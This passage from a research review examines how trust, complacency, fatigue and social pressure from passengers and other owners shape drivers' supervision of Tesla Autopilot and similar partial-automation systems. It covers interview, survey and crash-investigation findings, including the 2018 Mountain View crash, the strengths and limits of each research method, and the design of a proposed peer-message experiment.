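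Tesla may have good reasons to keep its software and some test methods from competitors, but RDW could probably publish how often its test drivers had to take over, and in which situations, without revealing how the software works. An owner who knew that the testers took over at one roundabout in 50, for example, could supervise more closely at roundabouts, whatever they thought of Tesla.

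## How social pressure combines with trust, habit and workload

An owner who knows where a system fails still has to be watching when the car reaches such a place. Whether they are watching depends partly on how long they have been driving, how often the system has worked before, and how much work supervision takes. Drivers may already be relaxed, tired or overloaded when they come under social pressure, so the same reassuring remark or nervous passenger can affect two drivers quite differently.

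### Why attention fades

Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Supervising a car on a quiet highway is this kind of task, because the driver may watch for hours without having to intervene. A break restores some of the lost attention.

Complacency here means monitoring a system too little because it has been reliable. It develops over weeks or months, and a rest break does not correct it. Each time a driver checks the road and finds the car doing the right thing, the check seems unnecessary. After a few hundred such checks, the driver may check less often, even when wide awake.

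Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, connect this problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of the "ironies of automation". Automation leaves people to deal with its failures, but makes them worse at doing so because they are less engaged and less practised. Suryana and colleagues also cite Banks, who found that drivers monitoring partly automated cars often became complacent.

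### Autopilot and FSD Beta in 2022

If reliability makes drivers complacent, we would expect them to watch an unreliable system more closely. In 2022, many Tesla owners had both Autopilot, which they used mainly on highways, and the much less reliable FSD Beta, so they could compare the two. Nordhoff and colleagues used the same 103 interviews as Nordhoff and De Winter, and counted how many owners mentioned each change in how they drove or felt. A dash means that they gave no count for that system.

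| What owners described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | – |
| More mental or physical work | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| More awareness of their surroundings | 47 | – |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Relying on the system too much | 22 | – |
| Letting their mind wander, or nodding off | 15 | – |
| Taking their hands off the wheel for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |

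Owners said they had relaxed as they gained experience with Autopilot. One had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another felt comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email from the boss. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 440 to 580 metres in that time. The email gave this owner a reason to look away, and familiarity with the road and the car made it feel safe. But the same owner had also read a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so Autopilot may only have made an old habit easier.

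Owners described gripping the wheel and keeping a foot ready when using FSD Beta. One claimed to drive at "200% attention" with FSD Beta and about 80% of normal attention with Autopilot. When asked where they usually put their hands, 48% chose the bottom of the wheel for Autopilot. The most common choice for FSD Beta was one hand on each side (42%).

The extra attention was tiring. One owner took breaks from FSD Beta because of the stress, and drove manually when they wanted a casual drive. An unreliable system can therefore lead owners to supervise it more closely but also to use it less.

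The systems differed in more than reliability. FSD Beta drove in cities, where there is more to watch, and owners had used it for about 8 months on average, compared with 27 months for Autopilot. Some might have relaxed with FSD Beta too after another year and a half. The counts also show only how many people mentioned something, and the 47 who felt more aware of their surroundings may have been looking at the scenery or at other drivers' phones instead of the road ahead.

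### Newer systems

By 2024, FSD had improved, and some of its users described the same relaxation that Autopilot users had reported two years earlier. One of the 17 drivers interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues had driven "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand. Another said that on long drives you could zone out and forget you were driving. A software developer said that supervising FSD means being "alert in a different way than normal driving", because the driver has to monitor both the traffic and the car. Although he understood the task well, he had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway.

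The two sets of interviews involved different people and different questions, so they can't show how much attention to FSD fell between 2022 and 2024. But the change fits the idea that drivers relax as a system improves.

Federal crash investigators have found similar behaviour in drivers of another brand. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers the two BlueCruise crashes mentioned earlier. In San Antonio, the car's infotainment system distracted the Ford driver, who repeatedly looked away from the road with only minimal glances back. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, probably using a phone, and travelling at 72 miles per hour through a work zone with a limit of 45.

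Just before each crash, the driver of the car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicle, though the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver in the car behind could at least have reacted.

The Philadelphia crash also shows how hard it is to separate over-reliance from other causes. According to NTSB, the driver failed to respond because of the effects of alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction caused by over-reliance on the system and misuse of it. Someone that impaired might have crashed an ordinary car too, or might not have driven at all without the automation.

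### How strongly trust predicts other activities

Researchers later fitted a statistical model to the answers of 628 drivers from the 2021 survey of Level 2 users described earlier. It estimates how much each attitude predicts doing other things at the wheel when the others are held equal:

Other activities = 0.309 × trust − 0.015 × perceived safety + 0.130 × perceived benefits + error

Only the coefficient for trust is statistically significant. It is standardised, like those in the acceptance surveys, and amounts to roughly a third of a point on the survey's five-point scale for each standard deviation of trust. Trust also predicted how often people used the system (0.435).

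The link between trust and other activities is modest, since the model accounted for only 9% of the variation in those activities. Drivers reported everything in one sitting, so the activities could also affect trust. Someone who texts for a month without an incident may come to trust the car more.

The model doesn't include social influence, but it can be used to estimate roughly how much peers could matter if they acted only through trust. If praise from friends raised an owner's trust by 0.3 standard deviations, multiplying by the model's coefficient for trust, 0.309, would give an increase of only about 0.09 standard deviations in other activities. So if friends have a large effect on distraction, they probably also influence it in some other way, such as by making it seem normal.

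Drivers can recognise that they trust a system too much and still carry on. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) takes its title from one of 103 interviews, in which the owner went on to admit using Autopilot "too liberally". Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that correctly understanding the automation's capabilities and limits did not guarantee that people used it properly. Earlier sections suggest that owners need to be taught those limits, but teaching alone may not be enough.

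### The three-layer model

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way to consider these influences together, based on the work of the philosopher Florencia Luna. Luna objected to research ethics labelling whole groups as vulnerable. She argued that vulnerability builds up in layers, which depend on a person's circumstances and can sometimes be removed by other people. For example, a woman with an unwanted pregnancy has an extra layer of vulnerability in a country that criminalises abortion, but education or money may reduce her risk.

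Mukherjee and colleagues apply the word "vulnerable" to drivers, who have to answer for a system they didn't design and can't fully predict. Road-safety policy usually reserves the word for people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers sort what their 17 participants said into three layers, each with factors that add to the driver's vulnerability and factors that offset it.

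| Layer | What adds to it | What counterbalances it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological: trust, confidence and alertness | Seeing the car drive well or avoid a crash; believing it drives better than people do; growing confidence; less mental strain on long drives | Knowing that the system can fail, and where; being unsure what it will do; feeling responsible for staying alert |
| Operational: the work of supervising | Unpredictable behaviour; the need to take over quickly; having to monitor both road and system; badly timed braking or merging | Learning the system's habits; practice at taking over; using it only where it is predictable; nudging it with the accelerator |
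| Social: information, responsibility and support | Little instruction from the manufacturer; unclear responsibility and oversight; having to rely on one's own judgement; being able to subscribe without any training | Advice from other owners; learning by experience; news and public discussion of safety; trying to find out the system's limits |

Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that each layer is "internally ambivalent", meaning that the same factor can protect or endanger a driver. Trust can let a driver's attention drift, but can also keep them calm when they have to take over. Monitoring two things at once exhausts beginners, but with practice drivers learn from it to spot trouble early. Without official training, owners have gaps in their knowledge, but they also turn to other owners, who may know more than the dealer. A company that discouraged owners from relying on forums, without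 offering anything better, could make them less safe.

One interview participant felt less frightened by takeovers after managing a few, which seems like useful experience. Another sometimes switched FSD off "just to stay sharp", so that relying on it wouldn't weaken their driving skills.

The accelerator is a more worrying example. Mukherjee and colleagues list it among the things that make supervision easier, but pressing it can override a pause the car made for a good reason.

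### What the model can and cannot explain

The model is useful as a checklist. With it, an investigator who might otherwise stop after finding that the driver was on the phone would also ask how the driver learned to use the system and how the system had behaved on that road before.

The model covers less social influence than the name of its third layer suggests. That layer includes information and institutions, but not passengers who object, drivers who honk or friends who admire a reckless video. Anyone using the model to study social pressure would have to add these influences.

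The three layers also closely match the questions the researchers asked. Their first list of codes, based on the interview guide and three transcripts, already had the headings of trust, operation and social context. They then reworked these headings into layers. The participants' accounts fit the three layers, but could hardly have shown that there was a different number.

A larger problem is that the model doesn't predict the size of any effect. Suppose drivers look away 10% of the time, and either confidence in the car or reassurance from friends alone raises this to 15%. Drivers with both would look away 20% of the time if the effects add up, perhaps 35% if they reinforce each other, and perhaps only 15% if confident drivers ignore their friends. The model fits all three results because it allows layers to strengthen or weaken one another.

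The claim that trust is ambivalent adds to this difficulty. If trust can protect or endanger, the model can explain both a crash, because trust made the driver inattentive, and a narrow escape, because trust kept the driver calm. To be testable, it would have to specify beforehand when to expect each effect. Mukherjee and colleagues partly do this by proposing that trust helps when the system is consistent and the driver has learned how it behaves, and harms when the system is unpredictable or the driver lacks guidance. But even a very consistent system can make a rare mistake, and its drivers may be the least ready for it.

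### Peer reassurance and uneventful drives

Suppose a new owner's brother says he never worries about his Tesla on the highway. The owner tries looking away for a second or two and nothing happens, so the glances get longer. The brother probably formed his opinion on the same kind of easy drive, so his advice and the owner's experience aren't separate reasons to relax, and neither of them knows much about what the car does when a lane ends or a truck has stopped ahead.

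This combination is likely to reduce attention sooner than uneventful drives alone would. It may also lead the owner to use the system in more places. In the 2022 interviews, 48 of the 103 owners described using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, some because it seemed to work there and others out of curiosity or because they didn't know its limits.

A bad experience can outweigh other people's confidence. One FSD Beta user had seen a video of a Canadian driver with his hands in his lap and said, "Clearly, he hasn't experienced the things that I've experienced." Another owner admitted that they had trusted Autopilot too much until the car hit something in the road.

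Reassurance probably matters most before an owner has seen the system fail. An owner using FSD Beta in 2022 might have seen it fail on a single trip to the shops. If a system makes a serious mistake only once a year, an owner could go on believing the brother's reassurance for a long time.

### Fear of blame and fatigue

Fear of blame gives drivers a reason to watch the road, but a tired driver may be unable to watch more closely, as in the model where care has a limit. The safest response is to stop and rest, but some drivers turn the system on instead. One owner, who feared falling asleep for a second or two when driving home very tired, felt "significantly safer" on highways at night with Autopilot as a backup. Another found it handy after drinking too much.

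In the 2021 survey, only 22% of drivers agreed that they switched the system off when they noticed they were getting sleepy, and 62% disagreed. Many therefore leave it on when they are less able to supervise it.

The danger of driving tired with driver assistance depends on what the driver would do otherwise. A nurse who has to drive home after a night shift may well be safer with a car that keeps its lane, but someone who would have stopped at a motel is probably less safe. Autopilot seems to have led some owners to drive when they would otherwise have stopped or stayed home, since 44 of the 103 said they travelled more or took longer trips because of it. One drove 1,400 miles to Texas alone in about a day and a half, or around 22 hours at the wheel at 65 miles per hour, and doubted they could have done it without driver assistance.

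Fear of blame could even increase this use. The chief executive who told Mukherjee and colleagues that only the driver would be liable also felt nervous when returning to manual driving. A driver in that position who worries about causing a crash may see the system as safer, particularly when tired.

Blame may also keep other owners from learning about the danger of nodding off. People who expect criticism have a reason to keep quiet about it, as the embarrassed owner mentioned earlier might have done, so their friends hear mostly about the drives that went well.

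The evidence on tired driving is fairly direct, but any link to blame is a guess. None of the owners quoted in these studies said that fear of blame had led them to use the system while tired.

### A disapproving passenger and an unpredictable system

A driver supervising an unpredictable system has to watch the road and the car, and a nervous passenger gives them a third thing to monitor. The driver may try harder and still notice less, because they are checking the passenger's face or explaining why the car has just braked. They may also take over at the first sign of trouble, which spares the passenger worry but adds to the driver's workload.

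Social pressure has a clearer effect on when owners use the system. The 2022 interviews showed that some owners kept FSD Beta off when their families were in the car and tried it out when alone.

When the system is reliable and the road is easy, the same passenger might improve supervision, because the driver has attention to spare and could put down the phone just to avoid an argument. A passenger's disapproval may therefore help a bored driver even if it hinders a busy one, though this is conjecture.

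Better software could remove two safeguards at once, the driver's alertness and the passenger's complaints, because a car that no longer jerks and hesitates gives less reason for either. The driver may even take the passenger's silence as a sign that the car no longer needs watching.

### The 2018 Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, using Autopilot in a Tesla Model X he had owned for about four months. At a left-hand exit, the car steered into the gore, the triangle of pavement between the exit lane and the highway, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. He died in hospital that afternoon. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's records.

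| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds (560 feet) | Autopilot began steering left towards the gore. The car detected no hands on the wheel from about this point on. |
| 3.9 seconds (375 feet) | The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began speeding up from 62 miles per hour towards its set speed of 75. |
| Impact | The car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 miles per hour. The driver had not braked or steered away. |

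Huang had seen the car make this mistake before. The car's logs show that it steered left in apparently the same area on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On the day of the crash, an equally quick correction would have left almost four seconds to spare.

He also texted a friend on 19 March that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". According to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veered left before a fatal crash?*, his family said it happened so often that he had told both his wife and his brother. Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reports that a lawyer for the family also said he had told his wife about the car veering towards that barrier. He had taken the car in for service earlier that month over a navigation fault, but the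 service adviser could not recall whether he had mentioned the steering.

The car made an intermittent mistake and gave no warning of it. At that speed, with another car ahead, Autopilot would show its first alert only after three minutes without detecting hands. It had given two visual warnings during the last 19 minutes, one of which led to a chime, but none as the car entered the gore. The NTSB found that this monitoring was ineffective and contributed to the crash.

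Investigators concluded that Huang didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The game was open in the foreground when the car crashed, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it, though investigators couldn't tell from the records whether he was holding the phone. He had been driving for less than half an hour, and investigators ruled out fatigue.

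Phone logs show that the game was active during the driver's commute every day that week, including 19 March, when he caught the car's mistake. The evidence doesn't show whether catching it made him confident that he would catch it again, or whether it worried him but he later lost track of where he was.

Huang's wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. He watched YouTube videos about Autopilot and belonged to a Facebook group for Model X owners. The NTSB report does not record what he learned from either, or how his friend and family responded to what he told them. Nothing in it suggests that anyone encouraged him to look away. His wife told investigators that he loved games but never played them while driving, so she apparently had no reason to object.

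Huang's employer, Apple, had no policy on using phones while driving. The NTSB recommended that Apple ban employees from using company phones at the wheel, but did not name the lack of a policy as a cause of the crash. This social factor is therefore part of Huang's circumstances, but it does not explain why he wasn't watching the road.

Several of the protective factors that Mukherjee and colleagues list were present. Huang knew that the system could fail and where, had practice taking over there, and was in touch with other owners. Under the model, his reliance on Autopilot and its poor monitoring of the driver can account for the crash. But both were also present on 19 March, when he steered away in time, and the model gives no reason to expect a different outcome four days later.

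The crash also counts against a stronger claim by Mukherjee and colleagues, that changing one factor, such as trust or training, won't help unless designers consider the others too. A camera that detected Huang looking down might have saved him by itself. Repairing the crash cushion might have too. Another driver had wrecked it 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the state had fixed it in time.

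## How these effects are studied and what each method can show

Most research on this subject records either the social influence on owners or their supervision of the system, but not both. The Mountain View investigators could reconstruct the car's steering in detail, but they learned little about how other people affected Huang's driving. An owner can tell an interviewer what a spouse said in the car, but the interviewer can't check where the owner was looking at the time.

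| Method | What researchers observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Owners' reasons, in their own words | What owners actually did, and how common each reason is |
| Owner surveys | Attitudes and habits of hundreds or thousands of people | Behaviour that people forget or hide |
| Vignette experiments | How changing one detail of a story alters people's judgement | What the same people would do on the road |
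| Simulator and on-road experiments | Eyes, hands and braking in controlled conditions | Habits that take months to form and, in a simulator, real danger |
| Naturalistic driving with cameras | Everyday glances and hand positions | Drivers' reasons and, usually, other people's influence |
| Vehicle data | Takeovers, speeds and warnings on many drives | Who else was in the car, and why the driver acted |
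| Crash investigations | One failure in great detail | Similar drives that ended safely |
| Forums and videos | What owners tell and show each other | How the people who read or watch them then drive |

### From a transcript to a count

Much of the evidence on passengers, embarrassment and advice from other owners comes from interviews, and some of it is reported as counts. To produce their counts, Nordhoff and colleagues used software to transcribe 103 interviews and corrected the text against the recordings. They took their main categories from an existing framework for how new technology changes driving. The first author then read the transcripts line by line and grouped similar quotes into narrower categories, and the researchers counted how many people had mentioned each one.

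Suppose an owner says, "My wife hates how it jerks around, so I turn it off when she's with me. And if someone's right behind us, I just take over before they get mad." In Nordhoff and De Winter's scheme for the same interviews, the first sentence fits "discomfort", which covers passengers, and probably "erratic steering wheel movements" too. The second fits "road rage", meaning attempts to avoid confusing or angering other road users. The owner adds one to the count for each category, however many times he mentions it.

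The categories depend partly on the list the coder starts with. Nordhoff and De Winter started with another team's list of reasons for disengagement, which had a category for other road users but apparently none for passengers. They added categories for answers that didn't fit, so the passenger category probably came from what owners said rather than what the researchers expected to hear.

A count of mentions is best read as a minimum for the people interviewed. Of the 103 owners, 48 described using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, but some of the other 55 may have done so without mentioning it. The count also doesn't distinguish owners who tried this once from those who do it daily. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, which analysed data from 47 vehicles, found that most Level 2 use was on motorways, as the designers intended. Both results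 can be true, because many owners may use the system on other roads without driving many miles there.

Rare experiences can be missing from a study's results. Nordhoff and colleagues kept a category only if at least five people mentioned it. If 3% of owners had a certain experience and always mentioned it, a random sample of 103 would include fewer than five of them about 80% of the time.

Nordhoff and colleagues had one person code the interviews. They argue that this is necessary when the categories emerge from the interviews, and they discussed the results as a group. But a second, independent coder would have shown whether another reader sorts the quotes the same way.

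Simple percentages can make such agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders read 100 quotes and each assigns 10 to "embarrassment", but only 5 of these are the same quotes. They agree on 90 of the 100. Two coders who each picked 10 quotes at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

Kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

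A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders have a fairly weak grasp of what counts as embarrassment, even though they agreed 90% of the time.

### Who takes part and what they admit

Researchers who interview 17 randomly chosen owners have a 17% chance (0.9^17) of missing a view held by 10% of all owners. That risk is tolerable in a study meant to discover the range of owners' experiences.

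But neither the 17 FSD users nor the 103 Tesla owners described earlier were a random sample. Researchers found them through online communities, direct outreach and referrals. If only 5% of the people these methods can reach hold the view, the chance that 17 interviews miss it rises to 42%. If 1% do, it is 84%. Referrals increase the chance further because friends often think alike. Seventeen interviews with like-minded people might provide only as much information as ten independent ones, which would have a 35% chance of missing the view held by 10% in the earlier example.

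Recruiting more owners from the same forums would still miss anyone who hated the system, cancelled it and never visits a forum. If 103 interviewees were chosen at random from all owners, the chance of missing a view held by 10% of them would be practically zero, but that calculation doesn't apply to a sample recruited from forums.

These figures also assume that everyone who holds a view will say so. If half keep quiet, 17 random interviews will miss a view held by 10% of drivers 42% of the time. Drivers have good reasons to keep quiet about misuse. Those interviewed in 2022 were talking to a researcher on a recorded video call, and one question was "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?" Tesla had emailed them a warning not to become complacent and said their cars would send the company driving data to confirm that they were still eligible for FSD Beta. An owner could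 reasonably worry that admitting misuse would mean losing access, even though the researchers had no connection to that decision.

Many owners admitted misuse anyway, such as taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot on. These admissions are generally more credible than denials because most people gain nothing by inventing a lapse, though a few may be bragging. Low figures, such as the 1% in the 2021 survey who said they slept with the system on, deserve more suspicion.

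Researchers can make it safer for drivers to admit risky behavior by adding randomness to their answers. Each driver tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If 55% of drivers say yes to having fallen asleep with the system on, about 10% have done so, because heads account for about 50 percentage points and the other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully. This method needs many more drivers than direct questioning to give an equally precise estimate.

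### What surveys and their models can show about cause

Surveys can avoid the forum problem by sampling at random. For its 2025 survey of American drivers, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) drew respondents from a randomly selected panel and weighted their answers to match the census. When comparing themselves with other people, about half of drivers said they drove at similar speeds and 19% said they drove faster (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*). These questions concerned driving in general, but researchers could ask a random sample of Level 2 owners how much they think other owners watch the road.

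Even a perfect sample wouldn't show why people differ. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars let them steer without switching off the lane centering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. The design may well have kept those owners more involved, but they chose their own cars, so more cautious people may have bought that kind. Their answers were also predictions rather than reports of what they had done.

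Survey researchers often use a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once. It first combines answers to related questions into a score for something that can't be measured directly, such as trust. This reduces the effect of any one badly worded question. The model then estimates the strength of each effect the researchers have hypothesized, such as the effect of trust on texting.

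Researchers choose the arrows in these models based on theory. In the model from their 2021 survey, Nordhoff and colleagues drew an arrow from perceived safety to trust, meaning that people trust a car because they feel safe in it. Its standardised coefficient was 0.69. They note that other studies had drawn the arrow the other way. In a model with only these two scores, reversing the arrow would give the same coefficient and fit the data equally well.

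It is also possible that neither score affects the other. If brand loyalty had a correlation of 0.83 with both scores, it could produce the whole 0.69 correlation between them (0.83 × 0.83). In that case, making owners feel safer would not increase their trust.

A structural equation model can still provide evidence against a theory. For example, if approving friends increase distraction only by raising a driver's trust in the car, then among drivers with equal trust, those with approving friends should be no more distracted than the rest. A survey showing that they are more distracted would count against the theory. A survey showing no difference would be consistent with it, but also with other theories that predict the same pattern. To establish cause, researchers have to change something, preferably at random, and observe what happens.

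### Experiments in stories, simulators and cars

In the vignette experiments on blame, researchers randomly assigned participants to read different versions of a crash description and could therefore attribute differences between the groups to the wording. But the participants were judging an imaginary driver, and someone who blames that driver for reading the news may still read it in their own car.

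Simulators let researchers observe behaviour more directly and make the system fail at the same moment for every driver, which would be reckless on a public road. However, drivers know they can't be hurt, and an afternoon session is too short to produce the complacency that grows over months. Some researchers now try to combine the advantages of simulators and real driving. *Classifying Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Activation from Multimodal Driving Data* describes a method in which a person drives a real car whose movements are matched to a virtual scene.

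Researchers' findings can depend on what they choose to measure. In a controlled experiment reported in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 drivers repeated a drive five times with the automation on. Their individual glances away from the road tended to get longer over the first four drives, although they had their eyes off the road for around 20% of the time on every drive. Researchers who measured only the total would have missed this change, which matters because one ten-second glance is far more dangerous than ten one-second glances.

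Drivers' measured performance can also contradict how driving feels to them. Most owners in the 2022 interviews said Autopilot reduced their workload. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* measured workload with a detection task, in which drivers respond to small signals while driving and slower responses suggest a heavier workload. The results suggested that workload was higher with Level 2 automation than without it. The drivers may have watched the road more closely because researchers were testing them, while the interviewed owners were describing ordinary trips. Supervision can also be physically relaxing and still leave a driver little spare mental capacity.

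### Cameras in everyday driving

In naturalistic studies, researchers put cameras in cars and let people drive as they like. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues recorded drivers' glances and hands in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024; journal version 2025). They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people for a month. Twelve were men, and none had used partial automation before. Each got a half-hour lesson in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

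The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders. Trained annotators coded the video frame by frame from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after. Other annotators reviewed 40% of these clips, a much stricter check than most interview studies have.

| Around ordinary reminders | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Time with no hands on the wheel | Up 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30 to 36) |
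| Time looking away from both the road and the display | Up 9 points (7 to 11) |
| Time on activities unrelated to driving | Up 9 points (6 to 12) |
| Ordinary reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | From 262 to 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | From 4.2 to 1.5 |

Over the month, the drivers looked away from the road and let go of the wheel more, but they responded to the car's warnings before they became severe. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. This is direct evidence of a change that owners had only described in interviews.

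The percentages apply only to the seconds around a reminder. About a third of the ordinary reminders had no usable glance data because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems. The study covered software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot's monitoring relied on the steering wheel rather than the cabin camera.

The annotators recorded conversations with passengers, but the researchers grouped them with hands-free calls and voice commands. At least one of these activities took place around the time of 16% of the reminders. Mueller and colleagues didn't compare glances with and without a passenger, and they report no measure of what drivers' friends or families thought. The recordings include sound, so researchers could still check whether drivers looked up when a passenger complained.

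A second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), used the same approach with a different car. Between 2016 and 2019, 29 people around Boston borrowed Volvo S90s for four weeks. The researchers analysed 138.8 hours of driving on limited-access roads. They recorded how often drivers did things that take both eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating, but didn't code glances.

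| Share of time on such activities | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Level 2 system on, weeks 1–2 | Level 2 system on, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two groups, drivers were at first less distracted with the system on, but later more distracted. The striking last figure for group B comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with the system on. Group C drove for nearly 26 hours with the system on, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

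Researchers stressed the system's limits to groups A and B, but told group C about its benefits and demonstrated it before the drivers tried it. This resembles how an enthusiastic relative might introduce the system, and it may have encouraged group C to relax early. But Volvo dealers had also updated the software between groups, and group C drove more than twice as much as either of the others, so the study can't show that the introduction caused the difference. Reagan and colleagues recorded time spent interacting with passengers, but in a category of "other tasks" that also included singing.

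People in both studies drove borrowed cars. They hadn't paid for the system or recommended it to friends, and few would have had a reason to join an owners' group. The result can even reverse depending on whom researchers observe. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) compared two sets of naturalistic data. In one, drivers had 80% higher odds of being visually or manually distracted when they used lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control together. In the other, drivers were more distracted when driving without the systems, possibly because they didn't trust them.

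More recent studies mostly agree with the first set. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when the system was on. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) reports eye-tracking data from a year of real driving, in which glances inside the car were longer with lane centering on and shorter at higher speeds.

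Drivers may switch the system on because they already want to use their phone, in which case comparing distraction with the system on and off would exaggerate how much distraction the system causes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that will examine this question with data from over 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The published plan covers distraction and drowsiness but doesn't mention passengers or other social influences.

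### Vehicle records, crash files and posts

Vehicle data can cover many more drivers, but in less depth. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars ran software based on openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. This software either drove the car or recorded while the factory system drove. Some recordings came from the researchers' own area and others from volunteers, who are probably enthusiasts too.

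The main analysis was limited to 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. An analysis that measured only from the switch-off would therefore miss the start of most of these responses.

Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. They calculated time to collision, or how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it was lowest in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. The danger can therefore continue after the driver takes over, which matters for anyone who takes over in a hurry to please a passenger.

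Each recording includes video of the road ahead, but not of the cabin or the road behind. A driver who brakes because a spouse gasped therefore looks the same as one who brakes because of a hazard, and the video doesn't show a driver honking from behind. Researchers could learn more about why drivers take over by asking them for a short spoken explanation after each takeover.

Crash investigators can combine vehicle data with phone records and interviews to look for explanations, but they start from a drive that ended in a crash. If 8 of 10 drivers who crashed had been using a phone, that is little evidence that phone use caused the crashes unless investigators also know how many drivers used phones on similar trips and arrived safely. The Mountain View investigators had a small comparison of this kind, because the phone logs showed the same game active on earlier commutes.

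Forums and videos show social influence directly, because researchers can see the same posts that owners see. Researchers could use them to find out which faults owners warn each other about, or whether replies to a clip of misuse approve of it. They should sample posts from randomly chosen days instead of taking the most popular ones, which are popular partly because they are unusual. Even then, the number of posts doesn't show how many drivers are involved, and a clip with a million views might not have changed anyone's behaviour.

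### An experiment on peer messages

No study described here has randomly assigned owners to receive different messages from other owners and then measured where they looked. Such an experiment would directly test the central claim about social influence.

Researchers could recruit existing groups of about ten owners, such as local clubs or colleagues with the same car. They would randomise whole groups because a message sent to one member would soon reach the others. Every participant would drive with a cabin camera for two weeks before receiving any messages. For the next eight weeks, another owner would send each group a short weekly video. In half of the groups, this owner would truthfully report how many owners keep watching the road and explain their own reasons for doing so. In the other half, the same owner would talk about tyres and charging.

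The videos shouldn't mention where the system fails. If they did, and drivers supervised the system more closely, researchers couldn't tell whether the drivers were following a norm or using new information. A third set of groups could receive warnings about failures so that researchers could compare the two effects.

The main outcome could be whether a driver takes their eyes off the road for more than five seconds at least once in ten hours of driving with the system on. The number of hours needs to be fixed because people who drive more have more chances to look away. The researchers would also have to define "off the road" beforehand. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, used two definitions, the stricter of which counted only the view straight ahead as the road. A broader definition suits this experiment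 better because the stricter one would treat a mirror check as a lapse.

Suppose 40% of drivers who hear about tyres have such a long glance, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If they randomised drivers one by one, they would need:

Drivers per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

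The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in the middle measure how much the results vary by luck.

Randomising groups takes more people, because members of a group resemble each other and the tenth member adds less information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between groups. If it is 0.1 and each group has ten members:

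Drivers per arm = 353 × (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) = 353 × 1.9 ≈ 671

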